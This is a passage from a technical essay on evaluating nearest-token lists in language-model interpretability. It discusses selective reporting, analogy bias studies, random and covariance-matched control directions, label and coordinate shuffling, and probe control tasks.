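Some of the criteria are also lenient. One test compares the 20 tokens that a direction should promote with the 20 it promotes most in practice, and requires only two to match. Manvi and Tajreen waive this test in the first six layers, where agreement is often weak, and justify the waiver partly by their results. The search probably matters little for their main comparison, because the gap is large. In the attention output of layer 18, for example, their directions beat random ones by 0.38, when the required margin was 0.005. The search matters more for the perfect score, since a matrix that failed under one setting had other chances to pass.

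### Analogies that could not repeat a word

Researchers have already had a dispute about selective reporting of nearest words. It concerned *word embeddings*, an older technology that gives each word a single vector, and the analogies that people drew from them. To complete "man is to king as woman is to X", a program looks for the word $d$ with the highest value of

$$\cos(d, \text{woman}) - \cos(d, \text{man}) + \cos(d, \text{king}).$$

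The hoped-for answer is *queen*. In effect, the program makes a nearest-token list for a combined direction and prints the first entry. The same method completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with *homemaker*, which *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) presented as evidence of gender bias.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the usual programs for completing word analogies exclude the three input words from the answer. When they removed this restriction, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" gave *computer programmer* instead of *homemaker*, and "he is to doctor as she is to" gave *doctor* instead of *nurse*. No word embedding could have given *doctor* under the restriction, so *nurse* was weak evidence of bias.

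But *doctor* is also weak evidence of fairness, because the program tends to repeat the second word of any analogy when it is allowed to return input words. On a standard set of analogies with known answers, allowing this cut accuracy from 74% to 21%, mostly because of answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". Nissim and colleagues don't deny that word embeddings contain human biases, and they cite other work that shows it, but they object to using analogies as proof.

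The results also depended on other settings. Bolukbasi and colleagues' second formula looks for pairs of words that differ in the same way as *man* and *woman*, with a limit on how far apart the two words can be. They applied it to the 50,000 most frequent words. Nissim and colleagues tried five distance limits and seven vocabulary sizes on "man is to doctor as woman is to X". Across the 35 combinations, the answer was *gynecologist* 16 times, *nurse* seven times, *nurse_midwife* four times, *doctors* and *woman* three times each, and *midwife* twice. *Gynecologist* was missing from the original results because it was the 51,839th most frequent word, just outside the cutoff.

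Choosing an entry from further down the list gives even more freedom. Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce analogies about race and religion from a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues. One answer reported in the paper's third version had an average rank of 7,172 in their reproduction, and another averaged about 212. They couldn't tell which formula the paper had used, so the true ranks may have been better, but four of the six analogies did not appear in the top ten under any formula they tried.

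A search can easily confirm what the searcher expects. In the first version of their paper, Manzini and colleagues accidentally entered their queries the wrong way round, as they later confirmed, and still found examples that seemed to show the bias they were looking for. Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the word in position $N$ print all of the top $N$.

Independent raters can reduce the influence of the researcher's judgment. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to mark which analogies were stereotypes and which were nonsense. But the instructions gave *doctor* and *nurse* as an example of a stereotype, so the raters knew what kind of pattern the researchers had in mind.

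### When chosen examples are fair

A hand-picked example is fine as an illustration if it is labeled as hand-picked. The drinks list illustrates the idea of a nearest-token list more clearly than a randomly chosen list would. One example can also show that something exists, such as a GPT-2 value vector whose nearest tokens are mostly food and drink. But the list alone doesn't show that the vector represents food and drink, because a search through tens of thousands of vectors will find some striking lists by chance.

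A few examples can't show how common something is. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) sorts the output embeddings of the model OLMoE-1B-7B into groups of similar tokens and prints nine of them, including *bee, bees, Honey, hone, Bee*. The caption says that most groups are related in grammar or meaning. The nine come from a total of 6,160 groups, produced in five runs of 10 to 5,000 groups each, so they could all look excellent even if most of the others did not. Supporting the caption's claim would require a random sample of groups.

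### A procedure for sampling and disclosure

It is safest to settle the rules before reading any lists. The researcher writes down the model, the matrix, the layers and components, the score, which end of the ranking to use, the value of $k$, any rule for deleting tokens, and what will count as a theme. If the rules need some trial and error, the researcher can try them on a few directions and draw the real sample from the rest.

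Publishing the code afterward is useful but doesn't replace setting the selection rules in advance. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations of the form "with a higher income, you would have got the loan". It finds that cherry-picked explanations can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Even if others can reproduce the stated procedure, they can't be sure that the people who chose the explanations followed it or left out no alternatives. The paper therefore argues for setting constraints in advance. Token lists have the same problem, because code can reproduce three published lists perfectly without showing that the researcher discarded 50 others.

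The next step is to draw lists at random and record the random seed so that others can repeat the draw. Reading every list is rarely practical. Geva and colleagues' annotators took 8.5 minutes per list. At that rate, reading the lists for all the value vectors in the smallest GPT-2 would take more than 5,000 hours, while a sample of 120 would take 17 hours. Drawing the same number of lists from each layer ensures that every layer is included.

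The researcher then publishes every list in the sample, with the tokens in their original order and the fragments left in. The full set can go in an appendix or data file. The main text can show a few lists, either chosen by a simple rule, such as the first five drawn, or labeled as the five clearest.

Finally, the text states the denominator, including any layers, settings and runs that the researcher tried and abandoned. A sentence such as "We read both ends of 120 vectors, found a theme in 70 of the 240 lists, and show the clearest three" would be enough. Avrahamy and colleagues give this kind of information for a method based on nearest-token lists that they compared with their own. They tested the nearest-token method on 20 neurons, ten from each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B, and report a score of 4% on a test of completeness where chance would give 20%. The sample is small, but readers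 can judge the result because the paper reports the sample size along with the score.

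## Comparing a list with lists from random directions

The 20% in the examples above was an assumption. A researcher can measure how often meaningless directions give good-looking lists in a particular model by drawing random vectors, making a list from each, and counting the lists that seem to have a theme.

### Building the control lists

The researcher makes each random list the same way as the real one, including any filters, and changes only the direction. For a model with $d$ dimensions, this means drawing $d$ independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The resulting vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the draw is called *isotropic*. In GPT-2-large, which has 1,280 dimensions, scoring the whole vocabulary takes about 64 million multiplications per direction. An ordinary laptop can make a thousand lists quickly, and rating them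 is nearly all the work.

A fair comparison applies the same filters to the real list and the control lists. Suppose the researcher deleted known glitch tokens from the real list and moved later tokens up to fill the gaps. If the control lists still contain such tokens, the real list may look better for that reason alone. Selection can bias the comparison in the same way, so if the real list was the clearest of 20, it should be compared with the clearest of 20 random lists.

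When a method searches for good directions, the control needs to use the same search. Avrahamy and colleagues start from a neuron's weight vector and rotate it until a few tokens score far above the rest. Different random seeds led to much the same directions, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs. They take this as a sign of real structure, but a search that starts from a random vector might also find the same few directions each time. Running the search from random vectors would show how good a list it can produce without a neuron's weights.

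The length of the random vector can affect its nearest tokens if the vector first passes through the model's final normalization, which may add a constant. *Backward Lens* (2024) describes this problem in GPT-2, where vectors with a length close to zero return roughly the same tokens as the zero vector. Rescaling the vectors produced fewer unclear tokens, such as *VIDIA*, and more tokens related to the word under study. The random and real vectors should therefore have the same length before normalization.

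The researcher keeps every control list, including any that look suspiciously good. An isotropic draw is as likely to give $-v$ as $v$, so the lowest-scoring tokens for $v$ provide a second control list without another draw.

### Three random lists from GPT-2-large

One researcher tried this informally on GPT-2-large, ranking tokens by cosine similarity with $k = 10$, and posted three of the lists on a research forum.

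| Random vector | Ten nearest tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | characterized, Stra, Ire, sent, Shelter, Pil, stro, wired, Kor, Maul |
| 2 | Columb, 1900, sher, paed, 000, mx, female, alt, GW, lvl |
| 3 | determines, conserv, distinguishes, emphasizes, consists, operates, independent, operate, encompasses, consisted |

Six tokens on the third list are verbs in the third person singular, and *operate* and *consisted* are other forms of verbs already on the list. The researcher estimated that perhaps 20% of random vectors gave a list like this, in which many of the tokens had something in common. Most gave a jumble like the first two lists.

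The 20% figure is rough, because one person judged the lists by eye, knowing that every vector was random, and the post doesn't give the number of lists. A more generous reader could also have counted the second list, taking *mx*, *alt*, *GW* and *lvl* as abbreviations. Even so, the estimate shows that a neat list of ten verbs is weak evidence of meaning in this model.

Related tokens must tend to reach the top together, because independent draws can't explain the third list. If verbs of that form made up 1% of the vocabulary, or about 500 tokens, the chance of getting exactly six of them in ten independent draws would be about one in five billion.

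### Why related tokens arrive together

Across random directions, the correlation between two tokens' scores equals the cosine between their embeddings, and the proof is short. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the embeddings of two tokens, rescaled to length 1, and let $v$ be an isotropic random vector. Each score $u \cdot v$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The covariance of the two scores, which here equals their correlation, is

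$$E[(u_a \cdot v)(u_b \cdot v)] = u_a^\top E[v v^\top]\, u_b = u_a \cdot u_b = \cos(u_a, u_b).$$

The middle step works because the entries of $v$ are independent and have variance 1, which makes $E[vv^\top]$ the identity matrix.

Dividing a score by the length of $v$ gives the cosine similarity. With 1,280 dimensions, that length is close to $\sqrt{1280} \approx 35.8$, so a token's cosine with a random direction roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/35.8 \approx 0.028$. The exact distribution has slightly thinner tails, but the difference barely matters with this many dimensions.

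If the scores of 50,000 tokens were independent, the highest would be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean (a cosine of about 0.12) and the tenth highest about 3.54 (a cosine of about 0.10). A cosine of 0.12 is an angle of 83 degrees, so even the nearest token to a random direction is almost at right angles to it.

Now suppose the top token belongs to a cluster of 40 tokens, any two of which have cosine $\rho$. Given that the top token scored 4.2, the score of another member follows a bell curve with mean $4.2\rho$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With $\rho = 0.6$, the mean is 2.52 and the standard deviation is 0.8. To reach the top ten, the token has to score 3.54, which is

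$$\frac{3.54 - 2.52}{0.8} \approx 1.28$$

standard deviations above its own mean. The chance of that is about 10%, and with 39 other members we would expect about four to make it.

| Cosine between cluster members | Mean score of another member | Chance that it passes 3.54 | Expected number out of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.68 | 2% | 0.8 |
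| 0.6 | 2.52 | 10% | 4 |

At a cosine of 0.06, another member would join the top token in about one list in 50.

The figure of four is too high. It ignores that the other members must all score below the top token, which makes a high-scoring cluster less likely. It also fixes the score needed for tenth place at 3.54, although each added member raises it. Correcting for both lowers the average to between one and two. The number also varies a lot between directions, because the members' scores rise and fall together. Often no other member appears, and occasionally five or more do. That would produce mostly jumbled lists with a few strikingly coherent ones, as in GPT-2-large.

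A loose cluster can have the same effect if it is large. By the same rough count, if the top token belongs to a group of 500 tokens with a mutual cosine of 0.3, about four other members of the group would also appear in the list. This may be why the third list's theme is grammatical, since many more tokens share a verb ending than share a topic.

The researcher who made the GPT-2-large lists gave a geometric argument for expecting random directions to give jumbled lists. A random direction is nearly at right angles to every token, so the scores of a cluster of related tokens should resemble those of a random sample of the vocabulary. Scores within a cluster should then vary about as much as scores across the whole vocabulary, while the averages of different clusters should differ much less. If so, the top ten tokens would mostly come from different clusters. The researcher said they hadn't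 thought hard about this and could be badly wrong.

The argument holds for loose clusters but not for tight ones. We can write the score of each token in a cluster as

$$s_w = \sqrt{\rho}\, Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; \varepsilon_w,$$

where all members share $Z$, each has its own $\varepsilon_w$, and all of these are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The variance within the cluster is then $1-\rho$. With $\rho = 0.06$, which the researcher measured between *female* and *alt* on the second list, it is 94% of the variance across the vocabulary, just as the argument assumes. With $\rho = 0.6$, it is only 40%, and the shared part can lift the whole cluster. If a vocabulary had 1,000 such clusters, the luckiest would have a $Z$ of about 3.2 and an average score of about 2.5, and about two of its 40 members would pass 3.54.

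### Three million directions in GPT-J

A much larger experiment used GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 50,257 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. The experimenter drew three million isotropic directions and recorded which token had the highest dot product with each one. On average, a token should come first about 60 times.

510 tokens never came first. They included 85 (64%) of the 133 glitch tokens that other researchers had listed, compared with 1% of the whole vocabulary. They also included 72 of the first 93 tokens, which are the single letters, digits and punctuation marks of an American keyboard. The experimenter guessed that these rank low because the tokenizer usually merges single characters into longer tokens, so the model rarely has to predict one alone. One token came first 1,760 times. The ten tokens that came first most often included accented capital vowels, odd strings of characters,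 and the words *gif* and *kids*.

The experimenter then replaced GPT-J's embeddings with 50,257 random vectors and repeated the test. Each token came first between 16 and 146 times. The much more uneven counts for the real embeddings must therefore come from training rather than from the test.

One explanation for the missing tokens is that their embeddings lie inside the cloud formed by the others. If a token's embedding is a weighted average of other embeddings, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't score higher than all of them in any direction. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a token that comes first once in a million draws would still have a 5% chance of never appearing in three million. A token that never comes first can still come second or third, so these 510 tokens may appear further down a control list.

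The shape of the cloud fits this explanation. In *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) measured GPT-J's token embeddings and found that nearly all have a length of about 2. Their average is 1.718 from the origin, and most tokens lie about 1 from that average. About 1,000 tokens are unusually close to it, some within 0.06, while a few outliers are as far away as 1.3. Mwatkins first pictured the tokens as lying where two hollow shells meet. Commenters pointed out that any bell-curve cloud in so many dimensions looks like a shell from any reference point, and mwatkins added a note saying so. One commenter, Dmitry Vaintrob, was still surprised that the average was so far from the origin.

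The large average matters less to a nearest-token list than it might seem. If $\mu$ is the average embedding and $\delta_w$ is the difference between a token and that average, the token's score is

$$e_w \cdot v = \mu \cdot v + \delta_w \cdot v.$$

The first term is the same for every token, so only $\delta_w$ affects the order. A token close to the average has a short $\delta_w$, so its score can never rise far above the middle of the ranking. Under the normal approximation, a token a fifth closer to the average than the rest would come first about a hundredth as often, and one 1.3 times as far away would come first about 35 times as often. In the experiment, the token that came first most often did so about 30 times as often as the average token, so differences in distance could account for most of the unevenness.

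The shared $\mu$ also raises the cosine between two tokens. In GPT-J, two unrelated tokens would have a cosine of about 0.74 for this reason alone. If a pair has a raw cosine of 0.9, subtracting $\mu$ from both embeddings reduces it to about 0.6. To estimate how often tokens will appear together, a researcher should use the cosine after subtraction. Any measure of a list's coherence that averages the raw cosines between its tokens, including the one in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, needs the same correction. In a model like GPT-J, 20 tokens chosen at random would score about 0.74 on such a measure.

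### Tokens that keep coming back

Even GPT-J's most frequent top token came first in only one list in 1,700. If the same string heads several of 100 isotropic control lists, the procedure is probably biased toward it, for example because of a very long embedding or a constant that the normalization step adds. A researcher can check for this by counting how often each token occurs across all the control lists. A token that supports a real list's theme should count for less if it also appears unusually often in the controls.

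Directions taken from the model's activations behave differently from random ones. Nearest-neighbor searches in many dimensions often produce *hubs*, a few points that are among the nearest neighbors of a great many others. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave each model three sets of 50,000 text excerpts, each 20 words long, and recorded the model's ten most probable next tokens for each excerpt. If all tokens appeared equally often, each would be in only a handful of the lists for a set. In every model and every set, at least one token appeared in more than 10,000 of the 50,000 lists.

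The leading hubs were common tokens such as *the*, *and*, the comma and the line break. They were usually sensible guesses. On one set of excerpts, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% of the time when it wasn't. Which tokens were hubs also varied with the kind of text, and tracked how common tokens were in the corpus the excerpts came from.

Isotropic controls can therefore mislead a researcher about directions made from activations. Suppose the researcher averages the activations for a set of polite sentences and gets the list *the, and, of, in, a*. Random directions would almost never give that list, so it would easily pass the comparison, and a rater could correctly label it "function words". But the average activation for rude sentences, or for train timetables, might well give the same list. Subtracting one group's average from another's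 should remove most of this shared effect, provided that common words are equally likely in both groups of texts.

Nielsen and colleagues found a different kind of hub when they measured ordinary distances between the vocabulary's vectors. These hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and the string *madeupword0000* in OPT, and were unrelated to how common a token was. OLMo's were word fragments such as *glimp* and *supernat*. This affects anyone who uses a token's own embedding as the direction, for example to list the nearest neighbors of *doctor*. Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for hubs in these comparisons, but not in the model's own predictions, where hubs are useful guesses.

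### Random directions in more recent models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either the GPT-2-large or the GPT-J experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The 20% estimate may not hold for newer models, because their vocabularies are larger and cover more languages and more code. GPT-OSS-120B has 201,088 tokens and 2,880 dimensions, so the top cosine for a random direction should be about 0.08. The share of lists with an apparent theme is harder to predict because it depends on how tightly the tokens cluster.

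*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* reports an average cosine of 0.88 among the top 20 tokens of one singular vector in Gemma-2-2B. These tokens imitate English printing from before the nineteenth century, when a long form of the letter *s* was in use. Part of the similarity may come from an offset that all tokens share, as in GPT-J. But if most of it remains after the offset is subtracted, a random direction that happens to pick up one of these tokens will probably pick up several others. A reader who didn't know about the cluster might be impressed by the resulting list of antique spellings.

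Several papers from 2026 use random directions as controls, but mostly to study a model's behavior. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) concerns a direction that makes a model decline to answer. In a single run, pushing Qwen3-4B along random directions instead produced no clear systematic change in how often it abstained. The cosines between the random directions and the abstention direction were within about 0.02 of zero, as expected in a space with 2,560 dimensions.

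*Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) also uses Gaussian directions, along with a second set restricted to be exactly at right angles to the two real directions, so that these controls have no component along either. The restriction would change little for a nearest-token list, because a random vector in 2,560 dimensions has on average less than 0.1% of its squared length in the plane containing the two real directions.

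The closest recent experiment is in *GEMS* (2026), which modifies a model by adding vectors meant to represent outlooks such as utilitarianism. The paper measured whether a vector raised the probability of a related group of words in each of 50 cases. The real vectors did so in about 77% of cases on average. The researchers also put random vectors from three seeds through the same pipeline. The 18 results averaged about 48% but ranged from 10% to 76%.

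If a random vector raised or lowered the words' probability by chance in each separate case, nearly all of the 18 results should have fallen between 36% and 64%. They ranged from 10% to 76%, which suggests that a single random vector pushes a whole group of related words up or down fairly consistently, as we would expect if related tokens have correlated scores. *GEMS* treats the contrast between the averages as confirmation that the real vectors work through their meaning. The contrast is reasonable evidence, since all six results for the real vectors were significant and pointed the same way. But the best random result almost equaled the average real one, and three seeds are too few to show how often that happens.

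Token lists are sometimes published without a random row even when adding one would be easy. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) prints the top three tokens for directions from five methods. For a Qwen3-8B direction meant to capture programming with dates, the paper's own method gave *=datetime, _utc, .strftime*, while two of the others gave *negotiations, conditions, interests*. The paper presents this as one of two illustrative cases. A random row would matter less here than usual, because the researchers chose the theme before they saw the tokens. If 200 tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000 concerned dates, a random direction would put one of them first in only about one list in 750.

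### Choosing the kind of random direction

Isotropic directions are the easiest random controls to make, but a real list can outperform them more easily than it can other random controls. They spread their length evenly over all the model's dimensions, including those the model hardly uses, whereas real directions favor some dimensions over others. A real list that looks better than isotropic controls may therefore get its theme from the part of the space that all real directions occupy.

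The same criticism applies to a control that randomizes the model. If every token embedding were random, *dog* and *Dog* would be unrelated and control lists would contain no near-duplicates, so almost any real list would look meaningful. For singular vectors, a researcher could keep the real embeddings and decompose a matrix of Gaussian noise, but each resulting vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so this amounts to isotropic sampling.

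Randomizing the model can also leave some structure in place. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, on real word vectors and on Gaussian noise. The autoencoders did better on the word vectors than on the noise, but by a smaller margin than they had on artificial data built from sparse features. Results on both improved when the vectors first passed through a small untrained network. An untrained network can therefore make its inputs look more structured, so a control that uses one may not be free of patterns.

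A *matched random direction* shares some statistics with the real directions. The simplest version matches the mean and spread of their entries, as Geva and colleagues did for their random vectors. With a single mean $m$ and a single standard deviation $s$ for all entries, this changes the orientation very little. The mean shifts every draw along the vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, and the share of squared length along that vector is $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$. When $m$ is a tenth of $s$, the share is about 1%, and the other 99% is isotropic. The spread affects only the length, which doesn't alter the ranking.

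Matching each coordinate separately controls for more, because some models have a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest. It still treats the coordinates as independent, so it misses directions that combine several of them.

A stricter control matches the *covariance*, a $d \times d$ matrix $\Sigma$ that records how every pair of coordinates varies together. To draw from it, the researcher finds a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = \Sigma$, draws an isotropic vector $g$, and uses $v = Lg$, adding the real directions' mean if it is to match as well. The correlation between two tokens' scores then becomes

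$$\frac{e_a^\top \Sigma\, e_b}{\sqrt{(e_a^\top \Sigma\, e_a)(e_b^\top \Sigma\, e_b)}}.$$

For example, two tokens with embeddings $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ have a cosine of 0.36, so their scores have a correlation of 0.36 under isotropic sampling. Now suppose that real directions have a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the other two. If the controls match this covariance, the covariance of the scores is $9 \times 0.36 = 3.24$, each variance is $3.24 + 0.64 = 3.88$, and the correlation rises to 0.84. The two tokens will then usually appear in the same lists. If real directions vary more along a dimension that separates verbs from nouns, covariance-matched controls will contain many lists of verbs, and a real list of verbs will no longer stand out.

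Estimating $\Sigma$ requires many real directions. With only 120 vectors in a space of 768 dimensions, the estimated covariance covers at most 119 dimensions, and every draw is a linear combination of the 120 vectors. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 value vectors in each layer, which is enough to estimate $\Sigma$ for a whole layer, though the estimate is rather noisy.

Researchers can also blend recorded activations directly, by subtracting their average and adding them up with random weights. If the weights come from a normal distribution, this is equivalent to covariance matching, because the blends have the same covariance as the activations, up to scale. The number of activations in each blend matters a great deal, because a blend of only a few still resembles each of them. If $m$ activations have equal lengths and weights and are at right angles to one another, the blend has a cosine of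 $1/\sqrt{m}$ with each, which is 0.71 for two activations and 0.1 for a hundred. A blend of one activation about cooking and another about tennis could therefore give a list with both food and sport in it, and a rater would be right to see both themes.

A control of this kind may therefore carry real meaning, as the random neurons that Avrahamy and colleagues compared with known concept vectors surely did. If a real list fails to beat such controls, its direction may still be meaningful, just no more so than a typical direction in that layer. Failing to beat isotropic controls is more damaging, because they can have meaning only by accident.

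It therefore makes sense to compare the list with lists from both isotropic random directions and random directions matched to the covariance of a few thousand real ones. If the list beats only the isotropic controls, it may reflect a tendency that many directions in the layer share. Neither the arrangement of the vocabulary nor the layer's overall statistics readily explains the theme of a list that beats both.

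A difference of mean activations depends on the particular texts used to compute it, including their topics and lengths. Even the covariance-matched control doesn't account for those texts, so the researcher has to reuse them and randomize only their labels.

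## Comparing a list with shuffled controls

A shuffled control uses the researcher's material but randomly reorders one part of it. That part can be the labels of the example texts, the coordinates of the direction, the token names attached to the embeddings, or the tokens in a set of finished lists. Each shuffle removes a different association, so a list can outperform one control but not another.

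### Shuffling the labels

Suppose a researcher has 50 polite prompts and 50 rude ones, and subtracts the mean activation of the rude prompts from that of the polite ones. To make a label-shuffled direction, the researcher shuffles the same 100 prompts, labels the first 50 "polite" and the rest "rude", and repeats the calculation. The prompts, layer, ranking and any filters stay the same, but the labels no longer depend on the text.

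The shuffled control tests whether the method produces themed lists even when the labels are random. If all 100 prompts are about restaurants, almost any split will leave more mentions of soup in one group than in the other, and the shuffled lists may be full of food. A food theme in the real list would then be weak evidence about politeness. Isotropic random directions would rarely give a food list, so comparing the real list with them would not reveal the problem.

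Shuffling doesn't usually remove all of the politeness. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations for polite and rude prompts, and suppose that $k$ truly polite prompts land in the shuffled "polite" group. Leaving aside the variation between individual prompts, the new direction is

$$\frac{k\mu_+ + (50-k)\mu_-}{50} - \frac{(50-k)\mu_+ + k\mu_-}{50} = \frac{2k-50}{50}\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

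When $k = 25$, the shuffle removes the true difference completely. When $k = 30$, a fifth of the difference remains, and when $k = 20$, a fifth remains but points toward rudeness. Across shuffles, $k$ has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so typically about a tenth of the difference remains, in either direction. About 16% of shuffles remove the difference completely, and about 7% keep a fifth or more.

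The rest of the direction is sampling noise. Prompts of the same kind differ in topic and wording, so two groups of 50 never have quite the same average. If each of the $d$ activation coordinates has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise has length about $\sigma\sqrt{2d/50} = 0.2\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 768$, that is 5.5. If the true difference has length 10, a typical shuffled direction contains 1 unit of politeness and 5.5 of noise, so its cosine with the true difference is 0.18.

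But a tenth of the true difference isn't always negligible. The length of a direction doesn't affect the ranking, so the remnant's effect depends on its size relative to the noise.

| True difference as a multiple of the noise | Cosine with the true difference, real labels | Typical size of the cosine, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.71 |
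| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.89 |

In the last two rows, many control lists would show the politeness theme at one end or the other. The real list might then fail to beat them because the concept is so strong. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the remnant and the noise both shrink by the same factor, the square root of the number of prompts.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes this problem in a steering experiment, where researchers add a direction to a model's activations and measure the change in its behavior. The score of the direction for a user's intent was the difference in feedback between adding and subtracting it, over 24 items. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the real direction scored 14 and twelve label-shuffled ones scored between −10 and 10. In an earlier run on a larger Qwen model, one of the twelve shuffled directions tied with the real one. The paper therefore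 calls label shuffling a conservative control and prints all the scores.

Printing them all is good practice, because the twelve scores average only 0.3, which hides how extreme some of them were. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) gives only summary figures for its controls. Pushing a model along the real direction changed the relevant logit difference by 2.39 per unit, compared with 0.0018 for label-shuffled directions and 0.0001 for matched random ones. The contrast is impressive, but positive and negative effects can cancel in a summary figure, so it would help to know the largest shuffled effect too.

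A researcher can remove the politeness difference left after shuffling by requiring each shuffled group to contain 25 truly polite and 25 truly rude prompts. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses a similar control when training models on another model's word choices, alongside a plain shuffle: the shuffled choices must differ from the originals on half of the prompts. Balanced shuffles show more clearly what lists look like without politeness, but the usual permutation test assumes unrestricted shuffles and can overstate significance with only balanced ones.

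### When something else goes with the label

Label shuffling can't detect a confound, meaning another property that varies with the label. If the polite prompts are all questions and the rude ones are all statements, shuffling the labels breaks their link to both politeness and questions, so the real list will beat the controls even if its theme is questions rather than politeness.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), for example, models tested on whether one sentence contradicts another get contradiction items right almost only when they output "contradiction", and wrong when they output "entailment". A direction computed from successes and failures therefore captures a preference for one answer over the other, whether or not it captures any reasoning. One remedy the paper considers is balancing the answers within the success and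 failure groups before computing the direction.

Another option is to shuffle labels only among examples that share the suspect property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for *probes*, small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Its probes predict which states from a chain of reasoning lead to the right answer when researchers patch them into the model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The paper therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat this control. The average margin was 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

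Suppose 40 of the 50 polite prompts are questions, but only 10 of the 50 rude ones are. Shuffling separately within questions and within statements leaves 40 questions in the "polite" group and 10 in the other, so the control direction keeps the whole difference due to questions. On average, 32 of the 40 questions and 2 of the 10 statements in the "polite" group are truly polite, which makes $k = 34$ and leaves 36% of the true difference. This control keeps more politeness than a plain shuffle does, so it is harder for a real list to beat. If every polite prompt is a question and no rude one is, shuffling within questions and within statements changes nothing, and the researcher needs new prompts.

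### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019) popularized random labels as a control in interpretability with *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to identify parts of speech and then to predict a random tag assigned to each word. A word kept its random tag in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing them.

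A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Both did about equally well on the real task, but the network was so good at memorizing that its success was little evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

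*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a paper on geography, later adapted the method. It randomly permutes the true answers instead of inventing tags, and averages the results over ten permutations. This is close to label shuffling for directions.

A difference of means can also fit random labels well. In the example with 768 dimensions, the two shuffled groups differ by 5.5 standard deviations along the direction computed from them, so the direction would separate them almost perfectly. On new prompts, it would do no better than guessing unless the shuffled labels still partly matched true politeness. Real activations vary more in some dimensions than in others, which reduces the separation, but sorting its own training prompts is still weak evidence that a direction is meaningful.

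*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although its other results suggested the opposite. One likely reason for the high score is that an activation that identifies a word already contains what a probe needs to look up that word's random tag. Similarly, a theme in a label-shuffled list may come from a real but accidental difference between the groups that has nothing to do with the label, such as more mentions of soup in one group.

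A probe that detected questions instead of politeness could be just as selective as one that detected politeness, so high selectivity does not establish that a representation encodes the target property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes too strong a claim when it states that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes that property.

### Shuffling the coordinates

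Value vectors and singular vectors come from the model's weights, so they have no labels to shuffle. The researcher can instead shuffle the direction's entries, turning $(0.9, -0.2, 0.1, 0.3)$ into $(0.1, 0.9, 0.3, -0.2)$, for example. The new vector has the same length, mean, spread and largest entry, but the large values are now in different coordinates, so any special fit between the direction and the token embeddings is gone.

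When no entry stands out, shuffling a direction's coordinates produces much the same thing as drawing a random vector with the same mean and spread. Shuffling is more useful when a few entries dominate. If one entry supplies 90% of the direction's squared length, the direction's list is close to a ranking of tokens by that coordinate alone, and each shuffled list is close to a ranking by some other coordinate. If the shuffled lists look just as coherent, the real list is no more coherent than a ranking by a single coordinate usually is.

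Like isotropic sampling, though, this control doesn't preserve which coordinates tend to be large in real directions, so a real list can score better than the control lists because of a feature that many directions in the model share.

### Shuffling the token names

A researcher can also keep the direction and the embeddings fixed and randomly reassign the token names. The top 30 scores stay the same, but the names beside them are now a random sample from the vocabulary. Drawing 30 different tokens at random gives the same control without calculating any scores.

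Like random embeddings, vocabulary shuffling is a weak control for a token list because it breaks up the vocabulary's natural clusters, including near-duplicates such as *dog* and *Dog*. The verb list from GPT-2-large would easily beat this control, even though the list came from a random vector.

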